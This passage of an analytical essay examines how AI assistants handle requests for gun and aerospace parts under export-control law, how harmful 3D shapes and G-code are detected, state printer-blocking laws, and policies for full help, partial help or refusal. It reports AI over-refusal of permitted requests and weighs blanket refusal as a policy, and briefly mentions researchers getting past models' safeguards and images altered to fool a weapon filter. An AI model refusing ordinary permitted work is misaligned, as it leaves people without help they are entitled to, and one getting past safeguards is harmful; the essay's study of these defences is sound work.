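Most of what a model has learned comes from public text, so the Institute's case depends heavily on its claim that the exclusions may not apply. It gives three reasons. First, a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contained. Second, some of the model's sources may not meet the legal tests for public information, especially the ITAR's list of channels. Third, a private reply to one user does not publish anything.

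The point about private replies is true, but it matters only if the information is new. A patent in the public domain stays there when someone reads it aloud to one person, and so does published information that an assistant repeats in a private chat.

Whether a model's output is new depends on what the model did. If an assistant gathers ten published facts about a missile fin and puts them in a sensible order, the list may be more useful than the scattered facts, but each fact is still public. The rules on classified information expressly allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it reveals something the separate facts do not. The ITAR's definitions of technical data and public domain have no such clause. A company could reasonably argue that collections of public facts are therefore not controlled, and the Institute's article does not address that argument.

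An assistant might also calculate how thick the fin must be from a textbook formula, a published figure for an alloy's strength and a published estimate of the load. Every input is public, but the thickness itself may not have been published. The exclusion for general principles covers the formula but not the answer it gives for a listed item. The Institute is probably right here. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel make the same point about biology, but two of them run the Institute's work on the subject, so this is hardly independent support.

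Build files mostly belong with the second case. A new CAD model consists largely of dimensions that someone chose for that part, and if the assistant chose them, they were not public before. A history of the fin or an explanation of how it works is more likely to repeat what is already in books. Some hard cases fall between the two. For example, if an assistant redraws a published drawing with one change, the old dimensions are still public but the new one might not be, and no one has decided whether that makes the whole drawing controlled.

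A model may also repeat controlled data that should never have been in its training set, a risk that Lexpert's *The anatomy of AI export-controlled projects* raises for Canadian companies. The developer might not know the data was there.

### Who is the exporter?

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to decide on and control the sending of an item. The ITAR do not define the term but implicitly use much the same concept. The Just Security article argues that a user in China cannot be the exporter because the user is the recipient. The company that built the assistant decides who may use it and which safeguards it has, so it is the best remaining candidate. The 3D Systems case supports this indirectly, because that company was responsible for sending out drawings it had not created.

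The reasoning covers only a foreign user and a company that both developed the model and runs it. If an American engineer gets a design from an assistant and emails it to a supplier in Taiwan, the engineer is the exporter. When a CAD company builds another firm's model into its own product, the CAD company knows the customers and the model's developer controls the training, so either might be the exporter. The Institute does not address open-weight models. Someone who downloads one and runs it at home receives nothing from the developer when the model generates a design.

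Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. An AI company could rely on these opinions for ordinary chats, as cloud providers can for their services. They would help much less if a reply contained a controlled design, because the reply would then transfer technology.

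### What happened in 2026

The Institute asked both agencies for guidance on what models produce, and neither appears to have issued any by early December 2026. Commerce did order Anthropic on 12 June to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The reported reason was that researchers had got past safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, not that the models could design aerospace parts. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June and withdrew the rest of the order at the end of the month, when it confirmed that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

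Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more sceptical. It argues that the company has not released the model, because a user who types a question and reads the reply never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS has written that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

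The essay is also the closest thing to a reply to the Institute, although it does not present itself as one. It considers Rozenshtein's suggestion that each answer might count as technology, and accepts that the company "obviously" releases an answer to the user. It objects that Commerce's letter was about whole models and named no controlled item that their answers would help to make. This objection counts against the letter but not against the Institute's argument, which concerns a particular answer about a particular item. Both positions can be right, because giving a foreigner an account may not be an export even though giving that person a controlled drawing is.

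Congress has been considering a bill to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the agency lacked that power in June. In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but the rule's summary does not mention AI models' answers. For now, an AI company has to rely on its own lawyers' reading of rules written before AI assistants existed.

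### Why asking about nationality does not work

An assistant can't reliably protect controlled data by asking users whether they are American and refusing technical help to anyone who says no, because people who wanted the data would lie. A location guessed from an internet address is also easy to disguise. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that when Commerce issued its order in June, Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time and shut the models off worldwide. If asking users had been enough, the company could have kept its American customers.

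Even a truthful answer about citizenship would not be enough. A permanent resident with a foreign passport is a US person, and a US citizen working in Munich can receive technical data without a licence only if conditions on security and use are met. Past citizenships also matter under the ITAR, and few people would think to mention them. An American who answers truthfully may also want the drawing for a foreign colleague.

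Nationality matters only once the information is known to be controlled, and an assistant is badly placed to determine that. An expert may need hours to classify one item. Automation may eventually help. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* reports promising early results from language models that matched items to the Commerce list, but it calls for tests on more realistic descriptions. But the bracket's status depended on its alloy, its production history and the aircraft it was for, and no classifier can recover those facts from a mesh. A user may not know them, or may lie about them to make the part seem uncontrolled.

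Refusing every foreigner would also do considerable harm and add little security. Most aerospace questions concern civil parts, published information or general principles, and a Canadian student who asks about an airliner bracket needs no licence for the answer. The Institute accepts that blanket restrictions would severely limit the models' usefulness, and that foreign users could turn to Chinese ones. It wants the agencies to be strict about the most sensitive technologies and more flexible elsewhere, and to consider what foreign models already provide.

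### Controlled access

Defence companies and universities have long dealt with the problem by checking people before they see any data. Their technology control plans set out who may work on a project, where its files are and how staff record access. The Institute recommends that AI companies adopt such plans for their employees, who may use unreleased models with weaker safeguards. The plans would combine staff screening, logs of what employees ask the model, secure networks, training and regular audits.

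An aerospace firm can apply the same method to an assistant. It gives accounts only to employees whose status it has checked, runs the model on servers in the United States, and lets only authorised people administer them or read the logs. Amazon and Microsoft sell separate cloud regions with screened staff for sensitive US government work, and customers can run language models there. The firm's export specialists classify the project when it begins, so the assistant does not have to guess whether a bracket is for an airliner or a fighter. Under the "trusted partners" exemption in June, Commerce likewise approved named organisations and their foreign employees instead of relying on what individual users said about themselves.

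These arrangements cost money and suit a defence contractor better than a hobbyist or a small machine shop. They also don't stop a verified employee from sending the finished design to the wrong place. Quickparts' American customers were entitled to have their own drawings, and the violation occurred later, when someone forwarded an email to get a price.

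## Recognising what a part is for

The mesh of a gun part, like that of the aircraft bracket, may show little about what the part is for. An assistant has to infer the part's purpose from the rest of the request. A detection program that receives only a file has less information.

### Words, files and conversations

The user's words are usually the best evidence of what a part is for, because people tend to say what they want it to do. But individual words can mislead, since a "receiver" may be a radio or the socket of a tow hitch, a "silencer" in Britain is often part of a car's exhaust, and spray bottles have triggers. A filter that searched for gun vocabulary would flag all of these and miss anyone who described a gun part in other terms. Even an assistant that reads whole sentences can be deceived by a user who lies about the part's purpose.

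A supplied file may contain clues to a part's purpose besides its shape. CAD models often include named features, comments and neighbouring parts, and an engineering drawing usually has a title block that names the product. Neighbouring parts are especially useful, since a housing modelled around an electric motor is probably for that motor. Exporting the model to a mesh discards nearly all of this information.

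Earlier conversation can show what an ambiguous request is for. A request for a stiffer spring needs no further explanation from a user who has spent an hour restoring a staple gun, but the assistant should read it differently if the user has been talking about hurting a neighbour. Context can also mislead, because a novelist who asked about a murder weapon may later want a shelf bracket. An assistant can at least ask what the part is for, although it usually cannot check the answer.

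### Why shape alone does not settle purpose

Objects with different purposes can have the same shape, like a spring that fits both a rifle and a staple gun. An STL file doesn't record units, so the same file can describe a keyring ornament or a life-size replica.

Parts with the same purpose can also look very different. Pistol frames vary between designs, and someone would have to specify for a program which half of an AR-15 is the receiver.

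A part's shape still gives some indication of its purpose. Few harmless objects look like a complete pistol, apart from toys, props and replicas, but hobbyists like to print those, which makes detection by shape harder.

### A test on image-to-3D models

The most detailed evidence on detecting harmful shapes concerns image-to-3D models, which turn a picture into a mesh. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these models, four open and two commercial. Its 114 seed images fell into three groups: simple weapons such as knuckledusters; components such as gun receivers, keys and the housings of card skimmers; and replicas, including toy and science-fiction guns. Altered versions brought the set to 1,057 images, including the originals.

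Two AI models that can read images compared views of each generated shape with the original picture and scored from 1 to 5 how well the shape kept the features that make the object harmful. A 3 meant that the overall form and proportions were right but the fine details were blurred, while a 4 or 5 meant that the harmful features were clear. On the seed images, the six generators averaged between 2.86 and 3.36. Liu and colleagues emphasise a range of 3.12 to 3.66, which uses the higher of the two grades for each object. A typical result therefore had the right overall shape but unreliable detail, much as *BenchCAD* found for ordinary parts. Guns and simple weapons scored highest, near 4, and the best open model did about as well as the best commercial one.

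Five people also rated each of 240 shapes from two of the generators. Their rankings agreed moderately with the AI graders', with correlations generally above 0.5 for one grader and above 0.4 for the other, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When the researchers introduced increasingly severe visible faults, the harmful-feature score fell from 4.68 to 4.37 and then to 3.19, so the grades did respond to the geometry. This evidence is good enough for comparing generators but only weakly supports a claim about any single object. The graders were also told that the shapes came from potentially harmful concepts, which may have pushed the scores up.

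The commercial services' moderation flagged three requests, or 0.28%, none of which used an unaltered seed image. Roughly 300 of the images appear to show toy or science-fiction guns, which a service might reasonably allow. Excluding those raises the rate to 0.4% at most. Liu and colleagues told the two companies in January 2026 and had received no reply when they submitted the paper, so the services may have improved since.

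All these scores concern the outside of an object. The researchers chose objects whose danger shows in their shape and excluded those that depend on hidden mechanisms, electronics or special materials. An object can look convincing without working, and they do not claim that every generated shape would work. The results therefore apply more to knuckledusters and replicas than to gun frames, whose legal status depends on what they can hold. The test included no aerospace parts, for which shape would probably reveal even less.

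Liu and colleagues also searched three public model-sharing sites for 83 of their objects. They found something broadly similar for 85.54% of them but a precise match for only 42.17%. The precise matches were mostly standard items, and the missing ones were mostly customised or obscure. An image-to-3D model could therefore help more with unusual objects than with common ones, though the percentages depend heavily on which objects the researchers picked.

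### Three defences and their combination

A company can screen the picture before generation, change the generator itself, or check the finished shape. Liu and colleagues tried all three, paying particular attention to hard negatives, which are harmless items that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a decorative necklace that looks like a knuckleduster.

Four existing image filters, designed mainly to catch conventional harmful content such as nudity, caught between 0% and 27.3% of the harmful images. The filter that caught none was still 64% accurate, because about 64% of the test images were harmless. The researchers then trained a filter specifically for dangerous objects. It caught 87.0% of the harmful images and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the hard negatives, which are harmless images easily mistaken for harmful ones. Images altered to fool this filter reduced its success on components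 from about 90% to 70%.

The researchers retrained some generators to produce a plain cube whenever the picture showed a known type of harmful object. They used 200 harmful shapes, plus 250 harmless ones to preserve the generators' normal performance. In one generator, harmless shapes at first became much worse and then mostly recovered with further training, but altered images of harmful objects still got through more often than unaltered ones. In the two Trellis models, which represent shapes differently, no setting improved safety without making harmless shapes worse.

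To test shape checking as a defence, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 harmful shapes, 200 harmless look-alikes (hard negatives) and 800 ordinary objects. The best classifier was right more than 85% of the time overall but only 67.3% of the time on hard negatives, so it wrongly flagged about one in three of them. A much simpler method, which measures distances between random points on the surface, was right on 87.6% of the hard negatives but did less well overall. Better analysis of geometry alone is unlikely to prevent these errors when a toy and a pistol have nearly the same exterior. Liu and colleagues recommend adding information about context.

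Combining the defences worked much better than using any one alone. The picture filter alone let through about 30% of the harmful items and blocked about 4% of harmless requests. Adding the retrained generator cut the share of harmful items let through to below 5%, but raised the share of harmless requests blocked to about 11%. Adding the shape classifier as well left less than 1% of the harmful shapes, with an overall false-positive rate of 11%. For a generator that could not be retrained, the picture filter and shape classifier together left about 6%.

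### What a flag is worth when harm is rare

A detector that catches 99% of harmful shapes may still be wrong nearly every time it flags a request. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests for parts, of which 100 are harmful. Both numbers are assumptions, since nobody has published the real proportion. Suppose also that the detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 11%, close to the combined defence's results. It would flag 99 of the 100 harmful requests, but also 10,989 (11%) of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of its 11,088 flags would be correct.

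The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. Before screening, the odds that a request is harmful are 100 to 99,900, or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall ÷ false-positive rate) = (1 ÷ 999) × (0.99 ÷ 0.11) = 1 ÷ 111

The flag is useful evidence because it multiplies the odds of harm by nine, but those odds start very low. An assistant that refused every flagged request would turn away 111 harmless requests for each harmful one.

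A second stage helps because a larger share of the requests it receives are harmful than at the first stage. Suppose, again using invented rates, that it reads the conversation behind each flag, catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly keeps 5% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then examine the requests it keeps and correctly judge 90% of both the harmful and the harmless ones.

| Stage | Harmful requests still flagged | Harmless requests still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
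|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 99 | 10,989 | 0.9% |
| Detector and second stage | 94 | 549 | 15% |
| Both, then human review | 85 | 55 | 61% |

Each stage also misses some of the harmful requests, so 15 of the original 100 now get through instead of one. But at five minutes a case, reviewing only the flags that survive the second stage would take about 54 hours, compared with 924 hours for every flag from the detector.

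The improvement depends on the second stage using different evidence. If it also used only shape, it would wrongly flag many of the same toys and props as the detector. If it wrongly kept half of the harmless requests instead of 5%, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Words, neighbouring parts and earlier conversation are therefore more useful here than another geometric classifier.

The result also changes with the setting. If 1,000 of the 100,000 requests were harmful, about 8% of the detector's flags would be correct before any second stage. A service that attracts people interested in weapons might have a similar proportion of harmful requests, while a classroom design tool would probably have a far lower proportion than originally assumed. The false-positive rate would also change, because it depends on how many of the harmless requests are for look-alikes.

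### Screening at the file-sharing site

At Thingiverse, a large site for sharing 3D models, an AI tool already scans uploads and flags suspicious files, and a person then decides whether to remove them, according to Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection*. The site bans functional firearms, critical gun parts and accessories that make guns more lethal, but it welcomes costume props, airsoft models and toy replicas. It introduced the system after pressure from Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney. The article gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many gun parts the tool misses or how many toys its reviewers have to clear.

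A sharing site is a good place for human review. The reviewer has a title, a description, and usually some pictures and the uploader's other models. A delay of a few hours does little harm, and one decision covers everyone who might have downloaded the file. But the site has no influence over files people get elsewhere, including those an AI model writes for them.

### Screening at the printer

A printer can in principle block a file from any source, including an open-weight model on the user's own computer, but it normally has the weakest evidence of what the part is for. Most printers work from G-code, which can run to millions of lines, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The code need not include a description of the object.

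A program can recover a recognisable shape from G-code. *C3PO* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proposes two methods. In one, a program reads the G-code before printing starts, draws the object's outline from three directions and classifies the drawings with a neural network. In the other, cameras record the object as it prints, and the program stops the job once it classifies the object as a weapon with enough confidence. The second method avoids handling a huge file, but part of the object has already been printed by the time the program stops the job.

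The team built a database of 62,200 images for the first method and 671,677 for the second, and called the results promising. All the images came from just 22 models in 10 classes, which included cups, horses, toy guns, gun-like objects and a single class for gun parts. Most of the variety came from rotating the same models. Success on such a collection is weak evidence that the methods would recognise a new design, and even weaker evidence that they would recognise a part that looks nothing like a gun.

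Commercial products exist too. Software from Print & Go, a small Spanish company, compares files with a library of known firearms and uses AI to judge whether a file resembles one. Bragg cited it in a March 2025 letter to the printer maker Creality. Tom's Hardware calls the system highly invasive because it can run inside the printer, use the printer's camera and pass personal data to the authorities. In July 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence asked Creality, Bambu Lab and Flashforge to adopt blocking technology, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026).

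### The state laws

Two states have turned such requests into law, but neither law yet obliges a printer to check anything.

| State | Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Start of the sales rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Part C of budget bill S9005 | Enacted 27 May 2026 | 2029 at the earliest, and only if the technology proves feasible |
| California | AB 2047 | Enacted 26 September 2026 | One year after state guidance, which depends on an industry standard |
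| Washington | HB 2321 | Proposed; apparently not enacted | July 2027 in the proposal |

A New York measure bars anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state without blocking technology, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). It passed 93 to 47 in the Assembly and 39 to 22 in the Senate, as recorded in LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). A working group has a year from its first meeting to recommend minimum standards. Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* provides that if the group decides the technology is not feasible, it reports that conclusion and the state need not issue regulations. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) puts the earliest start at 2029.

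California's law sets more conditions on its ban on selling printers without blocking technology. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's justice department must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether the standards body ASTM International has published a standard for the technology that shows it is feasible. Once ASTM has done so, the department has up to 24 months to publish guidance, and the ban starts a year later. If ASTM publishes the standard just before the cut-off of 1 July 2029, the ban might not start until mid-2032. If it publishes nothing by the cut-off, the department can stop checking and the ban never starts. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* notes that ASTM had no such standard when the legislature added these conditions in August.

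Many descriptions of the California law are out of date. Earlier versions set fixed deadlines, required manufacturers to attest that each model complied, and made it a crime to disable the technology to make guns. The legislature removed all three, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show, although the department may still choose to require certification. GovBuddy's summary still mentions a 2029 start and a new crime, but neither is in the text printed below it.

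The final law exempts printers that make only props for the entertainment industry. It also bars the state from bringing civil suits over gun files shared solely to develop or test blocking technology. Without that protection, a company might have been sued for distributing a library of gun files it had assembled to train a detector.

*Washington State Proposes Stricter 3D-Printed Gun Laws* reports that Washington's bill would have set a firm date of 1 July 2027. The bill does not seem to have passed, since Everytown counts California as only the second state to require such safeguards in its September announcement, which is linked in Dbt2's *California Mandates Safeguards Against 3D-Printed Guns* (2026).

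### Makers' objections and sponsors' replies

Makers and hobbyists doubt that the technology will work. All3DP's *Lawmakers vs Logic* calls Washington's idea technically and practically unfeasible. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his group supports the New York and California measures but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will get around it. He also warned that more aggressive blocking would stop more innocent objects. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-search software, replied that "geometric search is mature". He may well be right about finding parts that resemble a known design. Deciding what an unfamiliar part is for is harder, and the results on hard negatives suggest that this problem remains unsolved.

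False alarms would mainly affect people who print a lot. *3D Printing Nerd Challenges Lawmakers to Visit a Working Print Farm* describes Joel Telling's studio near Seattle, which has more than 50 printers making things such as Halloween props and educational robot kits. If 50 printers each ran four harmless jobs a day, a false-positive rate of 11% would stop 22 jobs a day, and even 1% would stop two. California's definition makes this worse because a printer may not start any job until an algorithm has cleared the file. The law does not specify who would hear an appeal when the algorithm is wrong. The opponents listed in the California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* include an aerospace company and community workshops.

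The other main objection concerns privacy. Mir (2026) writes in the EFF's *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder* that New York has mandated "surveillance and censorship" in every printer. How far that is true depends on the design, which neither state has chosen yet. A program that compared files inside the printer and kept no records would reveal little about the user, but one that sent every file to a company's server, or reported users to the police, would reveal a lot.

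Supporters reply that it makes sense to act before a gun exists. *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, saying that it "stops these weapons at the source". In ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Bragg says that blocking could be "a complete game changer". *Leading the Way*, by Moms Demand Action, a campaign group allied with Everytown, responds to concerns about disruption by saying that manufacturers will have time to comply and that the California law concerns future sales of consumer printers. The final law clearly gives manufacturers time to comply, but the second claim is doubtful because the text covers sales to "any person or business" and does not mention consumers.

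The feasibility conditions address the technical objection better than any of these statements, because they delay the mandates until someone shows that blocking can work. Their effect depends largely on how feasibility is defined. A standard that required only high recall on a library of known gun files would be fairly easy to meet, but it would leave false alarms unmeasured. A standard that also capped the false-positive rate on toys, props and ordinary brackets would be much harder to meet, but print-farm owners would know how many jobs to expect to lose.

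## Choosing between help, partial help and refusal

A printer with blocking software can only run a job or stop it. An AI assistant can also do part of the task, ask a question or refer the user elsewhere. The best option depends on the request and on how a company weighs the harm it might prevent against the burden on everyone else. People disagree about how to weigh the two.

### Five possible responses

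Full help means doing what the user asked in as much detail as the task needs, including a build file if the user wants one. Most requests for parts deserve full help. If the assistant has misjudged what a part is for, though, the mistake can't be undone, because nobody can recall a file once the user has it.

A safe completion gives as much help as the policy allows and leaves out the hazardous part. For example, Google says that if someone asks how to do the "Tide Pod challenge", in which people bite into laundry detergent capsules, its assistant Gemini should explain what the challenge is and why it is risky, without giving detailed instructions. Similarly, if someone asks for a pistol frame, an assistant could explain the law on home-made guns without providing a CAD model.

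Safe completions work badly when the user wants only the hazardous content, as with a request for just a build file. They also fail when the user can easily supply what was left out, since the assistant has then effectively given full help. The assistant also has to say what it has left out. Quietly supplying a weakened part would be dishonest, and it could injure someone, since the user might trust the file and print a part that breaks in use.

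A clarifying question is the most disputed option. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, tells an assistant to "never ask the user to clarify their intent" as a way of deciding whether to refuse. That makes sense for a question like "Are you building a weapon?", since a dishonest user will just say no. But the assistant can check the answer to a question about the design. Someone who wants a stiffer spring for a staple gun can say which staple gun it is, and the spring's measurements should fit that model. The assistant also needs this information to do the job well.

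Questions also help people who are honest but careless. An engineer who uploads a drawing marked as export-controlled may not have thought about who can read the conversation, and a question about authorisation could prevent an accidental violation. OpenAI's rule, applied strictly, would seem to forbid that question whenever the answer determines whether the assistant continues. Forbidding it is probably a mistake for export-controlled drawings, because violations typically result from carelessness, as when 3D Systems emailed customers' drawings to China to get a price quote.

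The assistant can also refer the user to a service that checks its customers or holds a licence, such as a gunsmith or an aerospace firm's own secure system. PTC sells a government edition of Onshape, its browser-based CAD program, to companies with export-controlled designs. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions programmes through which cybersecurity and life-science users can apply for looser safeguards, but it names none for guns or aerospace. A referral doesn't help if the service doesn't exist, costs too much or won't accept the user.

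The last option is to refuse and give a reason, which has to be true. An assistant would probably be wrong if it told an adult in Texas that printing a pistol frame is illegal, but it can truthfully say that the company doesn't allow it to design one. A reason also lets innocent users correct a mistake, for example by explaining that the "receiver" they want is the socket of a tow hitch. Refusing a request that the policy permits, known as over-refusal, denies the user help without improving safety.

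Some refusals fail because they still provide the help. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says they want to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume. A reply that declines to help with the bomb but supplies the formula for the volume of a sphere breaks OpenAI's rules, even though the formula is in school textbooks. The assistant should answer the same question if the user has shown no intention of building a bomb. OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has announced an illegal plan endorses the plan, regardless of how useful the help is. By the same reasoning, an assistant should stop helping with an ordinary sight mount once the user says they plan to shoot someone.

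### Refusing the whole category

The simplest policy is to refuse anything to do with gun parts or aerospace parts. The best argument for it is that an assistant can't reliably tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, and wrongly helping can do much more harm than wrongly refusing. A hobbyist who is refused loses some time and can buy a part from a shop. Wrongly helping may arm someone who could not have bought a gun, including a child. The City of San Francisco cites two cases from February 2024. In Santa Rosa, police arrested a 14-year-old boy for making guns with a 3D printer, and in San Jose, police found a printed handgun at the home of a juvenile suspected in several shootings. A blanket rule is also easy to state and treats everyone who asks the same way.

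The category has no clear boundary. It could include a novelist's question about gun law, a plastic prop and a bracket for an airliner's reading light. Companies that try to be very cautious end up refusing requests for things that nobody could use as a weapon. In the blog post *Has OpenAI and ChatGPT Joined the War Against Americans 2nd Amendment Rights*, the gun retailer Ammunition Depot complains that ChatGPT refused to draw a rack of rifles. One anecdote from an aggrieved retailer doesn't show how often this happens, but the complaint is reasonable, since a picture of rifles doesn't help anyone make one.

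Blanket restrictions would block even more legitimate work in aerospace. Civil aviation, university teaching and much ordinary manufacturing would lose the use of the assistant, which is why Just Security calls such restrictions unworkable.

A defender of the policy can narrow the category to working gun parts and the designs of military equipment. This narrower policy is respectable and removes most of the absurd refusals. But it requires someone to decide whether a part works and whether an aircraft is military, and the main attraction of refusing everything was avoiding such judgements.

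### Following the law where the user lives

A company could instead help with whatever is legal where the user is. Legislatures have already weighed gun owners' interests against public safety, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong. Nobody elected the people who run OpenAI or Google, so an engineer in San Francisco who dislikes guns has no obvious right to overrule the Texas legislature on what Texans may make at home. Google applies this idea narrowly, by barring Maps Platform customers from using the service to assist in the use of weapons where that use is illegal or probably illegal.

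In practice, the assistant can seldom check where the user is or whether that person may own a gun. Export controls raise a deeper problem, because the relevant law often isn't the user's own. An engineer in Munich may break no German law by receiving a drawing that an American company had no right to send. Even when the assistant has identified the right statute, the law may permit something dangerous or punish something harmless, as with the Manchester teenager's replica gun.

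Identity checks would solve part of the problem. Gun dealers already check identity and run background checks, so supporters can fairly ask why a company that supplies gun designs shouldn't do the same. But an assistant would have to check people who only want to ask a question, not buy a gun, and would then hold records linking their names to their questions. A company could avoid this by applying the strictest law in the world to everyone. A Texan would then get an answer based on the law in New South Wales, where possessing a gun file without authority is a crime, and the policy would differ little from refusing the whole category.

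### Helping with anything lawful or public

The most permissive of the four policies is to help if the request is lawful or the information is already public. Defense Distributed built a chatbot, GatGPT, on roughly this principle in 2023. According to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, Defense Distributed trained it on a mixture of open-source and proprietary gun files and texts. The company promoted the chatbot as part of a "Digital Second Amendment". Cody Wilson argued on The Weekly Reload Podcast that ChatGPT's restrictions keep it from discussing guns and other topics that OpenAI considers controversial, and that this gave GatGPT a potential edge.

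The marketing rests on a serious argument against refusal. A few companies now answer a large share of the world's questions, so their refusals affect what people can learn far more than one library's decision not to stock a book. If a fact is in print and the user has broken no law, a company that refuses is acting on a suspicion it can't support. Most of the people it refuses are innocent, and they have the least practice at finding the information elsewhere.

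The OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* classes GatGPT as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, but records no actual harm. This is weak evidence either way, because the entry's summary is AI-generated and dates from the launch, and harm from a chatbot's advice would be hard to trace. According to the podcast's notes, GatGPT also had some of the same accuracy problems as other AI systems. A wrong answer about guns can injure the person who asked, so removing refusals does not by itself make an assistant useful to gun owners.

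Less of what an assistant produces is "already public" than it seems, which is a more basic weakness in both the policy and the argument from availability. Defense Distributed doesn't follow the principle fully either. According to GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology, the company lets people modify and repost its gun files but admits only paying US citizens and residents to its own library. GNET also reports that the company has quarrelled with other groups in the movement over how to share designs. Whatever its reasons, the company accepts in practice that a supplier may have to ask who is receiving a file.

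Supporters could respond by limiting the assistant to repeating and explaining published material, without designing anything new. This version is easier to defend, but it still leaves a problem with gun files, because Commerce Department rules continue to control some of them after they are posted online. It would also disappoint most users, who want something made for them.

### Grading each response

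Under the fourth policy, the assistant considers how bad the harm could be, how much its help would add, what the user probably wants and how directly someone could use the output. A little algebra shows how these fit together. Let q be the chance that a request of this kind comes from someone who would use the part to do harm, u the uplift from the assistant's answer, H the harm if that person succeeds, and B the benefit to an honest user. Helping is worthwhile when

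(1 − q) × B > q × u × H

The directness of the output affects u. For a beginner with a printer, a build file usually has a higher u than a general explanation. The difference is smaller for a foreign state's engineers, because they can turn a written answer into a drawing themselves.

The formula gives clear answers at the extremes. The uplift u from a sight mount is close to zero, so the assistant should help. The benefit B of a conversion device is close to zero for private users in the United States, so the assistant should refuse. The formula is much less useful for parts between these extremes. Suppose one request in 1,000 for a certain part comes from a dangerous person and the uplift is two percentage points. The assistant should then help unless the harm is at least 50,000 times as large as the benefit. If only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the threshold rises to 500,000. Nobody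 knows which figure is closer to the truth for a pistol frame, so the formula can't settle that case.

Critics can use this uncertainty to argue against the whole approach. Unlike a blanket rule, a policy that depends on estimates no one can check may give two people different answers to the same request that neither could have predicted, and it may favor whoever gives the most persuasive explanation.

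A company can reduce the problem by deciding the clear cases in advance and publishing its decisions. The assistant would always explain gun law, never design a conversion device and use its judgement only on requests in between. Users would know how it would handle most requests, and outsiders could test whether the company followed its own rules. Just Security recommends a similar approach to export controls because it considers a demand for zero failures unachievable. Graded responses with fixed rules at both ends seem the best of the four policies, mainly because a company using any of the other three would have to adopt parts of this one to handle hard cases. It also takes the most work, since the company has to write down how it would treat dozens of kinds of part.

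### What the companies have published

No leading AI company has published that much detail. Their rules on weapons are mostly a sentence or two long, with little about parts.

The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that took effect on 12 November forbids users to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons". It is the only one of the three companies' policies that mentions export controls, in a clause against getting around licensing or export rules to acquire or transfer weapons. A separate clause forbids breaking any law in the user's jurisdiction. Anthropic explained in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, that the revision draws on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development.

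Read literally, the ban on designing weapons covers the Texan's pistol frame, since it has no exception for lawful home manufacture. It doesn't mention props, gun accessories or build files, and it leaves open whether a single part is a "weapon". Anthropic mentions toolpaths, the movements that a machine follows, only in a section on accidents. Its extra safety requirements there don't apply to toolpaths that a qualified person reviews before a machine runs them. That exemption concerns the risk of a machine hurting someone nearby and has no bearing on what the machine makes. The policy doesn't exclude whole industries, so a gun manufacturer could presumably use Claude for payroll but not to design a rifle.

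OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Read literally, "procurement" and "use" would stop an assistant from helping a licensed hunter choose a rifle or clean it safely, which is surely not what OpenAI intends. The policies don't mention export controls, parts or props, though they require approval for national-security uses and allow exceptions for particular partners.

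OpenAI has enforced its weapons rule. Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* describes a home-built machine that aimed and fired a rifle in response to ChatGPT queries. OpenAI found the project on its own and told the developer to stop. The case was easy because a video of a working gun leaves little doubt about purpose, so it doesn't show how to handle a request for one ambiguous bracket.

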